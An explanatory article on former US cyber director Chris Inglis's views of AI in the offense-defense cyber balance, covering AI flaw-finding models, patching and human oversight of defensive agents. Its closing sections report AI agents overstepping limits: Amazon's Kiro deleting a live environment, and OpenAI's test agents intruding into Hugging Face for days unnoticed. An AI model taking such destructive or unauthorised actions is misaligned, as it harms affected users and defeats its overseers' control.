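# Chris Inglis on whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

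## Who Chris Inglis is and why he thinks defenders have been losing

Chris Inglis is a former American intelligence official and the first US National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on the security of computer systems. Since leaving the White House in 2023, he has continued to speak about the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and interviewers often ask him how artificial intelligence affects it. AI can find software flaws and carry out break-ins, but it can also repair flaws and spot intruders, and specialists disagree about which side gains more. For years before current AI systems existed, Inglis had believed that defenders were losing mostly because of how they divide up responsibility and spend their money, and only secondarily because of the technology.

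Inglis has worked on both attack and defense. The National Security Agency (NSA), where he spent most of his career, intercepts foreign communications and also protects sensitive government networks. He worked in its information security branch from 1986 to 1991, later moved to the intercepting side, and was deputy director from 2006 to 2014. He then taught at the US Naval Academy and sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a national strategy for cyberspace. He was National Cyber Director from July 2021 to February 2023, and his office led the drafting of the national strategy that the Biden administration published the month after he left. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, elected him a trustee in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024).

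Some of his later roles are with companies that stand to earn more if organizations take his advice and spend on security. In 2023 he joined the strategic advisory board of Semperis, which sells software that defends and restores identity systems, the directories that determine who may log in to what. Claroty (2024), which sells protection for industrial and other physical equipment, put him on its advisory board. After his time in government, he also returned to Paladin Capital, which invests in cyber companies, as a strategic advisor. These ties call for some care with his recent statements, but he gave much the same advice in speeches as a serving official, and to the Senate in 2017, though he was already with Paladin by then.

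### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how hard and costly it is, at a given state of technology, to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. In cyberspace, the balance is usually assumed to have favored attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the standard reason: defenders have to secure everything an attacker might reach, while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

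Suppose a criminal sends a fake login page to all 1,000 employees of a company, and each employee independently has a one in a thousand chance of typing in a password. The chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the criminal has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one password. Training that halves everyone's error rate would still leave the criminal a 39 percent chance.

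Inglis's example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The attackers used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. "In defeating one person, they defeated all of us," he told the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2022, according to The Record's *Inglis*. He meant that one person's mistake had shaken the confidence of tens of millions of people.

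A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or method for using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, because the software's maker does not know about it or has not repaired it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but only on systems where somebody has installed it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and computers to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction.

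Resilience, the word Inglis uses most, is a system's ability to withstand an attack, keep its essential functions running and recover. It changes the calculation above. If a stolen password opens only one mailbox, the criminal has got in but hasn't achieved much.

### Choices before technology

Inglis gave his general diagnosis on August 7, 2025, in a keynote called "From Slide Rules to GenAi" at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas that drew 20,000 people that year, according to Black Hat (2025). The most reliable source for the talk is its abstract, which the security company Thinkst includes in its index of conference talks under the title *From Slide Rules to GenAi*. According to the abstract, dependence on widely distributed digital systems has created both great opportunities and dangerous weaknesses. Supply chains are fragile, shocks spread faster and hit harder than the usual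 methods of managing risk can handle, and the work of defense is shifting toward private actors. The proposed remedy is to build resilience along with innovation, form coalitions, and treat the technical, strategic and human sides as one system. The abstract doesn't mention any particular security tool, and it refers to AI only in the title and, indirectly, in a passing reference to "transformative technologies".

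The abstract says little about causes. *Address by the US National Cyber Director on cyber cooperation*, a speech Inglis gave while in office to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is the best source for those. He asked whether the poor state of cybersecurity is fate or choice, and answered, "I think it's choice." He argued that for forty years people had invested in what users can see, such as bandwidth and access to data, and had left resilience for later. In listing what needs fixing, he deliberately put doctrine first, by which he means roles and responsibilities. Skills come second and technology last, because most new security products respond to the latest failure and don't settle who is accountable for what.

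Inglis compares software to a car with no airbags or reliable brakes, on a road that nobody designed for safety, where the driver alone is responsible for arriving alive. Nobody accepts that arrangement for cars, aircraft or medicines. In software, he says, each supplier treats resilience as an afterthought and passes the product on, until it reaches the user, who has the least money and knowledge to fix it.

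The Black Hat keynote seems to have made a similar argument. *Why cybersecurity in 2025 is no longer just for security pros* (2025), a blog account of the conference, says he divided cyberspace into technology, doctrine and people, and compared current practice to fire departments with no fire prevention program. The account is second-hand, but it closely matches his earlier speeches. At DEF CON three years before, he had complained of endless drills for two- and three-alarm fires.

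According to an AI-written summary of the talk, Conference Intel's *From Slide Rules to GenAI*, Inglis observed that attackers turn to zero-days as a last resort, after they have tried human mistakes and failures of doctrine. The summary is weak evidence on its own, but the claim fits his Senate testimony, in which Inglis (2017) described procedural failures and human error as the main weaknesses that criminals, states and activists exploit. He advised organizations to spend as much time on roles and policies as on firewalls. If he is right about the order in which attackers work, an AI system that finds zero-days improves a method that many of them have rarely needed, though it could also make zero-days easy enough to find that attackers try them first.

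Other officials agree with much of Inglis's diagnosis. Jen Easterly, who used to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" such as insecure software, not creating entirely new risk. Sean Cairncross, the current National Cyber Director, who serves a different president than Inglis did, made a similar point in September, as reported by Starks (2026) in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, finds that AI could give defenders the advantage if they can keep up with faster discovery of vulnerabilities, but that this is "far from guaranteed" and missteps could give attackers the advantage instead. This finding is close to Inglis's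 claim that the balance depends on what people do.

The weak point is the word "choice", because in Inglis's own account of the supply chain nobody is quite in a position to choose. The supplier makes the decision and saves the money, while its customers, or their customers, bear the loss. A supplier who keeps shipping fragile software may therefore be acting sensibly in his own interest. So the argument is good evidence that technology does not fix the outcome, but much weaker evidence that the people with the power to change it have a reason to. Inglis knows this, which is why at DEF CON he wanted to make suppliers accountable for what they deliver.

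### Making attacks fail

In The Cipher Brief's *Former U.S. Cyber Chief*, an October 2025 interview at the Global Cybersecurity Forum in Riyadh, Inglis applied the diagnosis to crime. He said crime is a good subject for joint action because citizens of every country want protection from it, whatever their governments think of one another. But there are too many criminals to remove, and new ones will keep coming because entry costs little and the prizes are large. Inglis concluded that defenders should focus on stopping attacks and worry less about the attackers: "what if we just made it too hard for them to succeed?" Nobody would then have to track down each offender, because offenders would either fail or decide not to try.

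Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. In a hypothetical case, an attack costs a criminal $500 and brings in $50,000 if it works, so it is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above 1 percent. At 5 percent, the criminal makes an average of $2,000 per attempt. If defenders push the chance down to half a percent, the average attempt loses $250, and a criminal who is in it for the money should stop. The idea is attractive because defenders don't have to reduce the chance of success to zero.

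AI could make these attacks profitable again. In the same example, if an AI agent cuts the cost of an attempt from $500 to $50, the break-even success rate drops to 0.1%, and a criminal who succeeds 0.5% of the time makes an average profit of $200 per attempt. Defenders would have to reduce the chance of success about as fast as AI reduces the cost of an attempt, and AI might help them do that.

The argument also works only on attackers who weigh whether an attack is worth it. Inglis accepts this. He told a podcast that determined states will keep attacking despite good defenses, since "nothing can be made perfect", so the United States also needs ways to impose consequences, as reported by Kauffman in *Former National Cyber Director Chris Inglis*.

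To make attacks fail on that scale, Inglis proposes collective defense, in which governments, companies and individuals defend digital systems together, each with a known role. He says in the Riyadh interview that attackers already "crowdsource", with a vast array of them working on the same targets, and that defenders should do the same to them. He distinguishes concurrent action, in which everyone is busy at once, from collaborative action, in which people help one another do what none of them could do alone. He thinks defenders have an advantage in organizing because they can meet "in the light of day", while criminals have to use the dark web, the hidden part of the internet.

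That advantage is real, though it comes at a price he did not mention in Riyadh. Attackers can read public warnings too.

### The cooperation it needs

Inglis's favorite evidence that collective defense works is Ukraine. He told DEF CON that he, like many experts, had expected the country to have a very hard time against Russian hackers in 2022. It did better, and he credited years of preparation by its government, a public that was alert to the danger, and companies such as Microsoft, ESET and Cisco that read their terms of service as a duty to defend their Ukrainian customers. He concluded that an attacker should have to "beat all of us to beat one of us". The case is encouraging but special, because Ukraine was fighting an invasion and its foreign suppliers had unusually strong reasons to help. In normal times, a mid-sized American water utility cannot count on the same urgency or the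 same help from suppliers.

Cooperation in peacetime has gone less well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had expired a few days before the Riyadh interview, ending legal protection for American companies that share threat information with the government and one another. Inglis wanted the law restored as soon as possible, but he was "confident" that sharing continued behind the scenes because it is useful to all sides. He offered no evidence for that, and it seems slightly inconsistent with the rest of his argument, since organizations would not have needed years of urging to cooperate if usefulness were enough.

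The agency at the center of such cooperation has also shrunk. CISA's acting director wrote in a November 2025 internal memo that a vacancy rate of about 40 percent across key areas was hampering its work, according to the Daily Herald. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a year after Inglis's keynote, senior federal officials at the same conference called for stronger collaboration between government and industry. Two months later, the White House had an AI security task force with partnership problems and no visible role for CISA, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

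The present administration has recruited companies partly for another purpose. Geller (2026) reports in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that Cairncross has defended a private-sector hacking program in which businesses help the government deter cybercrime. The program is cooperative, but it targets criminals, who Inglis thinks are too numerous to remove.

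Defenders are still not working together, which is consistent with Inglis's claim that this is why they lose. But the record puts in doubt how soon they can start, which matters a good deal if AI is changing the costs of attack from one year to the next.

### Whom he thinks AI favors

Other writers have taken positions on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a near-term advantage for attackers, with room for defenders to catch up later. Maschmeyer, in *Deception and Detection*, argues that defenders have more to gain because AI is good at recognizing patterns but poor at the creative deception that attacks require. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

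In the statements where he speaks for himself, Inglis doesn't say whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In the Riyadh interview, his remarks on AI are about keeping humans accountable for what it does. When Axios asked him in February 2026 what worried him, he described a world in which AI both carries out and detects attacks, and human frailty enters when people must decide how far to trust its reports. Soon after leaving office, he discussed AI in cyberattacks and other national security risks on a CAFE podcast. These worries are about how people will use AI, and they are compatible with either side coming out ahead. The Mythos-ready briefing, a collective work from April 2026, takes a firmer position and lists him as a contributing author, but the list doesn't show which of the briefing's judgments are his.

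Inglis came closest to a forecast in Riyadh, where he said he was "bullish about what the defense can pull off" if defenders pool their efforts as attackers do. He was talking about states that back criminal gangs, and AI had not yet come up in the conversation.

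## Does AI that finds software flaws help attackers more than defenders?

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them. Anthropic first gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available.

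The Mythos-ready briefing, formally titled *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, followed five days later. In it, Evron, Mogull and Lee (2026) argue that AI now finds flaws and produces exploits faster than most organizations can repair their systems, so attackers gain more for the time being. Inglis is one of seventeen contributing authors, along with Jen Easterly and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization that helped to publish the briefing, counts more than 60 contributors and says the work took one weekend. Inglis has made no known statement about Mythos Preview or later models. His name on the list suggests that he accepts the briefing's general message, but readers cannot trace any particular sentence to him.

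### Why attackers may gain first

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to find software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and wrote a report with an example attack if it found one. A final copy weeded out reports that were correct but trivial.

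A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Writing exploits has become easier too. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, but it turned them into working exploits just twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

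Evron and colleagues repeat the comparison of 181 to 2, which comes from Anthropic's own laboratory. Firefox 148 had already fixed all the flaws involved, so the figures measure skill at writing exploits, not the number of ways into an up-to-date browser. Another Anthropic test, on about a thousand open-source projects, is more worrying for up-to-date software, because Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets and the earlier models took control of none.

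The briefing's other headline figure is the average time it takes for an exploit to appear, now about nine hours. It comes from the Zero Day Clock, a project by the security executive Sergej Epp that matched 3,533 cataloged vulnerabilities with exploits. The average was 2.3 years in 2018, 4.9 months in 2023 and 23 days in 2025. The decline is believable, but the nine-hour figure may be too low. It dates from March 2026, so if the clock groups vulnerabilities by the year they became public, it leaves out every 2026 vulnerability that attackers will need more than a few months to exploit. AI may have sped up the decline but did not start it, since more than four-fifths of the drop had happened by 2023, when AI was of little use for writing exploits.

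Carlini and colleagues note that the improvements that make a model better at exploiting flaws also make it better at patching them. Evron and colleagues report that AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, found twelve zero-days in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that OpenSSL adopted five fixes the company wrote.

But somebody still has to test each patch and then install it on every affected machine. Testing is necessary because a bad update can stop a hospital or a bank. Releasing a patch can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Mythos Preview can build exploits for flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched.

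A hypothetical example, not from the briefing, shows why installation matters so much. Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw one day after it becomes public, and an organization installs the patch on day 30, leaving it exposed for 29 days. If AI doubles the rate at which people find flaws, the organization faces twice as many flaws, each with 29 days of exposure. If AI gets the patch written a week sooner, but testing and installation take as long as before, exposure falls to 22 days per flaw.

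Attackers have little left to gain by moving faster. Exploiting the flaw after nine hours instead of a day adds only fifteen hours of exposure. Nearly all the remaining exposure time depends on how quickly people write, test and install patches, which fits Inglis's older view that defenders lose mostly because of how they organize themselves.

### What the briefing recommends

Most of the advice is meant to shorten those days or make them less dangerous. Evron and colleagues want organizations to use AI to find flaws in their own code now, give AI agents to every part of the security team, and drop risk estimates that assume exploits take weeks. Since some flaws will stay open, they also recommend limiting what an intruder can do by dividing the network into sealed-off parts, restricting what data may leave it, and using logins that a fake web page can't capture.

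They urge organizations to share warnings and help through industry groups, especially to protect those that can't afford good security. This resembles Inglis's collective defense, but the idea is too common in the field to identify him as the writer.

Some of the eleven priority actions are to start within a week, and others within six months. The most ambitious is a permanent "VulnOps" (vulnerability operations) team that would search continuously for zero-days in all the software an organization uses, including software it bought from others, and automate the repairs. Inglis has his own views on how much of that work to hand over to machines.

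Evron and colleagues recommend faster patching, but also a waiting period before installing new versions of outside software, because attackers sometimes hide malicious code in updates. They acknowledge that the two recommendations conflict and leave organizations to judge case by case. They also concede that the timetable may be unrealistic for some organizations, depending on their size and budget.

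They compare the task to Y2K, the date-handling error that programmers around the world repaired before January 1, 2000. Y2K is a fair example of what coordinated work can do, but it was one known type of error with a fixed deadline, and no adversary was looking for systems that had missed the deadline.

### The case for defenders

Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the White House's National Security Council, took the opposite view in August 2025, saying that AI helps defenders more. He spoke eight months before Mythos Preview, but the best arguments for his view are about the long run, and the new models' capabilities have not refuted them.

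One argument draws on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues point out that they did, but that fuzzers are now a standard tool of defense. A software maker can run one before it ships a product and find flaws before attackers have a chance to use them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course "eventually", though attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Anthropic sells such models and has an interest in that conclusion. The National Academies make a similar near-term forecast but are less definite about the long term.

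*Cybersecurity after Mythos* responds to the objection that flaws are practically endless, so removing one makes no difference. It points out that Mythos Preview found only one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD rather than a thousand, as one would expect if each further flaw is harder to find. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

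AI that finds software flaws could help attackers more at first and defenders more later. Finding flaws used to take so much skilled labor that attackers and defenders each found only a small sample of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI will let both search far more thoroughly. It expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, while patches reach users slowly, but expects defenders to benefit more in the end.

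Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders search it independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If attackers find a share *a* of the flaws and defenders find a share *d*, attackers end up with 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws on average.

| Share attackers find | Share defenders find | Usable flaws left to attackers |
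|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 1 |

When both sides improve together, defenders do much worse before they do better, and they are ahead of where they started only once they find more than 99 percent of the flaws. When defenders improve first, as in the last row, they gain immediately. Real searches are not independent, and if both sides use similar models they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. The calculation also assumes that a fix reaches every user at once, which Evron and colleagues doubt.

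CSET concluded in 2025 that the question has no single answer, and one good reason is that some products are much easier to patch than others. A browser maker controls its own code and can send updates to users automatically. A factory may depend on machines whose supplier no longer exists, and some utilities cannot patch quickly. The same AI model could therefore make the browser safer and the factory easier to attack.

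Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how fast people install patches and how long defenders keep earlier access to the strongest models.

### How fast patches arrive

Firefox is the most encouraging case. Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in it, all of them real. Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, according to Evron and colleagues, which meant another surge of repair work for Mozilla, the browser's maker. Only three warranted entries in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. That may mean most were minor, though software makers can also group many flaws under one entry. Either way, Mozilla is unusually well placed to handle them, because it has its own security staff and Firefox updates itself.

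When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, according to Carlini and colleagues. The low figure reflects a backlog more than negligence, because the team had been searching for only several weeks and has people check the most serious reports before sending them on. Those reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of the 198 reports they had checked, so the backlog probably contains many serious flaws.

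Volunteers and small teams have to deal with many of the flaws that AI finds. Reports of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, rose from two a week to ten in early 2026. Early reports often described flaws that AI had made up, but the later ones have all proved real. Developers have started deleting code so that there is less to attack. profserious concludes in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

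Official advice has since become more urgent. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models changes the risks for all organizations. The centre wants them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching within hours would remove nearly all of the 29 days in the earlier example, but many organizations cannot do this.

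### How long the head start lasts

Evron and colleagues expected other leading models to match Mythos Preview's offensive abilities within months. They expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to take six months to a year, reaching that level between roughly October 2026 and April 2027. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. It also cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from every eight months previously.

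A seven-month lead leaves little time to fix software flaws. Anthropic gives software makers up to 135 days after a report before it publishes the details. If a maker took all that time to produce a patch, users would have about eleven weeks to install it before a rival seven months behind caught up. For flaws reported later in the seven months, users would have even less time.

Similar abilities have already spread. profserious reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. By December 1, two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies. These exercises are easier than attacking a real network that people are monitoring, but the results suggest that one company's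 restraint can't protect defenders for long.

The head start also helps some defenders much more than others, because Project Glasswing covers selected partners and leaves out most organizations that build or maintain critical software. Attackers don't need the strongest model. In November 2025, months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty targets, for everything from first surveying a network to stealing data.

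Officials and AI companies agree that time is short. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told executives to make sure their organizations could hold up under pressure. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter urging people to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated within months.

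### Weaknesses that an ordinary patch can't fix

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Two days before the announcement, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he declined to name the algorithms.

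Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which describes attacks its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little help. The December weaknesses, by contrast, are in algorithms that people rely on now.

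Supporters of Bulazel's view can point out that the discoverers were companies that warned the government, and that defenders heard about the problem before any known attack. But correcting code does not repair a weakness in the mathematics, so every organization that uses the affected methods has to move to different ones. The US government is urging a faster switch to its post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI knew before almost anyone else and have good reason to hurry, yet they expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That could be almost seven months after the announcement, about as long as the estimated Chinese lag. Most other organizations will probably need more time.

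The weaknesses might not stay secret that long. The statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same ones, but if they did, a third laboratory could find them too. The companies note that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Moving to new methods also protects only future messages. If the weaknesses allow an attacker to read encrypted traffic, which neither company has said, anyone recording that traffic now could decrypt it later.

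## How much of cyber defense should be left to AI?

Few organizations can patch within hours, or stop an attack that runs at software speed, unless they let machines make some of the decisions. Since 2023, Inglis has held that AI can be allowed to do much of this work as long as people control it and are accountable for what it does. By August 2026, after several AI agents had broken into systems they were not meant to access, he sounded more worried about whether people would keep that control.

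Inglis's first known remarks on the subject came a few months after he left the White House. In May 2023 John Carlin, a former acting deputy attorney general, interviewed him for a podcast, CAFE's *AI & National Security* (2023). They discussed the "black box problem", the difficulty of finding out how an AI system arrived at its answer. The public episode notes list the problem but don't give his opinion on it.

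He said more that year in *We don’t all need to know exactly how AI works*, an interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. He said that he may not know what happens under the hood of his car, but he has a gas pedal, a steering wheel and brakes, and people need the same relationship with AI. He also thought it was a mistake to build a safe network and then "just watch it defend itself". The car is a good image of control, but a driver is present the whole time and can follow what the car is doing, which is often not possible for someone in charge of an AI agent that protects thousands of computers.

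### In the loop or on the loop

In Riyadh in October 2025, The Cipher Brief asked Inglis about autonomous cyber weapons that might escalate a conflict. He said nobody should want a weapon that can change sides in the middle of a war. But he wanted highly capable systems that carry out a line of action set by a human, on a scale no human could manage. He said the human should remain accountable and stay "on the loop".

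A human in the loop approves each action before the AI takes it, while a human on the loop sets limits, lets the AI act within them, steps in when something looks wrong, and answers for the result. Suppose a company's defensive AI wants to take 3,000 actions a day, such as locking an account or cutting a laptop off from the network. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, approval would take 100 hours of work a day, or about thirteen people working full-time. Two or three people on the loop could set the rules and check a sample of the actions, but they would miss many individual mistakes.

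Inglis admits that AI will think through complex problems much faster than its supervisors can, but he insists that the supervisors will remain accountable for it. That isn't odd in itself, since a ship's captain answers for what the crew does while he sleeps. But the captain can question the crew in the morning, and supervisors may not be able to question an AI in the same way.

An AI system may not be able to explain its work usefully. On a podcast in February 2026, Inglis told a story about "Lisa", an AI that could improve code instantly but could not explain why its version was better, or what "improved" meant. The host's summary, CISO Tradecraft's *The CISO Masterclass in Power, Purpose, and Performance*, concludes that a manager can delegate performance to an AI but never accountability. That rule is sound for assigning blame, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether to accept Lisa's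 code. Supervision therefore also needs records and explanations good enough for a person to judge the work.

### When AI reports the attack

The same difficulty is more dangerous when the decision is whether to strike back at another country. Inglis told Axios he worried about AI that both carries out and detects attacks. His concern was how a machine's reports build a person's confidence until "the human is willing to push the Big Red Button".

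He didn't explain how this would happen, but in one plausible sequence, a bank's payment system goes down. An AI detector classifies the failure as an attack and attributes it to a foreign state. Officials don't have time to recheck millions of log entries, and the detector has been right before, so they order a counterattack. The other state may have done nothing, or may have lost control of one of its AI agents. Its officials see an unprovoked attack, perhaps through their own detector, and retaliate.

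A very accurate detector can still mislead people in this way. In a hypothetical year, a detector examines 10,000 suspicious incidents, only one of which is an attack by a foreign state. It recognizes such attacks 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. That makes about 100 false alarms for each real one, so an official who acts on an alarm because the detector is "99 percent accurate" will be wrong about 99 times in 100. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent detector also flagged the incident, the odds that it was a real attack would rise to about even. A second AI built on the same model would help less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

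In this sequence a human approves the counterattack, but the approval is a weak safeguard because all the evidence came from the machine. The remedy is therefore to keep a person in charge and also give that person some evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as an intelligence report or a call to the other government.

Others share the concern. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios that a state could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent inside a system it had breached, and that the United States might respond outside cyberspace. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, said at an event at Carnegie Mellon University that a clash of cyber tools could escalate "almost accidentally". She describes a "double black box", in which officials use AI they can't fully interpret and secrecy hides how they use it from everyone else. But she also thinks the United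 States and its allies will need to respond to attacks faster than humans can.

### The case for fewer humans

Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicts in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that within five years AI agents will do both the attacking and the defending, "with not a lot of humans in either loop". He is starting an AI security company and would profit from such a future, but there is a good argument for his forecast.

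Attackers will not wait while a person approves the defender's response. Suppose an attacker's agent needs ten minutes to get from the first computer it breaks into to the customer database, and the analyst on duty needs thirty minutes to read an alarm and approve a response. The agent will reach the database first every time, even if the analyst always decides correctly. More analysts would help with a backlog of alarms, but each decision would still take too long.

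Some evidence suggests that defenders already have this problem. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) says Anthropic used AI to detect and stop the Chinese campaign that misused its coding agent, but the attackers were still faster. It calls for defensive agents that "react faster than any human". Technology chiefs of US intelligence agencies also expect attacks at speeds humans cannot match, and want to automate patching, according to GovCIO Media's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. The Mythos-ready briefing also advises giving security teams AI agents.

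In the same Axios newsletter, Inglis warned against completely removing people from the review of agents' actions. Axios paraphrased him as saying that defenders must be able to trace a decision to whoever was responsible and learn why it was made. Whether reviewing an action afterwards is good enough depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it.

Cutting a laptop off from the network by mistake might cost $200 in lost work, while letting an intruder spread from it might cost $1 million. If cutting it off reliably stops the intruder, it is worth letting AI do so at once whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 5,000. A person can review the decision later and reconnect the laptop. But a later review would come too late to prevent the harm from deleting data, shutting down a hospital's network or attacking another country, so a human should approve these actions first, even though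 waiting will sometimes let an attacker through.

Inglis gives similar advice about human staff. According to the CISO Tradecraft summary, he wants managers to define the "envelope" within which their team can act with full discretion. Doing the same for AI agents would allow the fast responses Mandia wants and keep a person accountable for the limits set on them. The two men may not disagree much, since Mandia predicts few humans will be involved and Inglis objects to having none. They could still disagree about whether a few people can understand enough of what the agents are doing.

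### Amazon's outage

The newsletter follows Inglis's warning with its own example, a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business that was unrelated to any attack. The outage involved an AI agent with permission to change live systems, and many defensive agents would need the same permission.

Amazon's engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. A senior employee told the Financial Times about two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent work without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

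Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. By its account, the outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also calls the claim of a second outage in its cloud business "entirely false". *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's article, adds that Kiro normally asks for authorization before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also usually requires a second person's approval, but nobody required it in this case.

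These accounts are compatible, since an AI agent chose the deletion and an engineer's permissions made it possible. In both, the deletion should have required a person's approval and didn't. Amazon reviewed the outage afterwards and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Supervision after the fact therefore improved the rules, but it could not prevent the first 13 hours of disruption.

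Establishing who was responsible proved harder, even with the records of a company as capable as Amazon. The argument started again in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal note had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, but that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting for which the note was written. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Even so, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a new approval step. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the retail problems to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki.

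Amazon's response supports Inglis's warning, at least for changes to important systems. It is weaker evidence about Mandia's forecast, because Amazon's engineers had time to wait for a signature and a defender under attack may not have that time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's researchers had turned off safety guardrails for the test. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. It also cites a Reuters report that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

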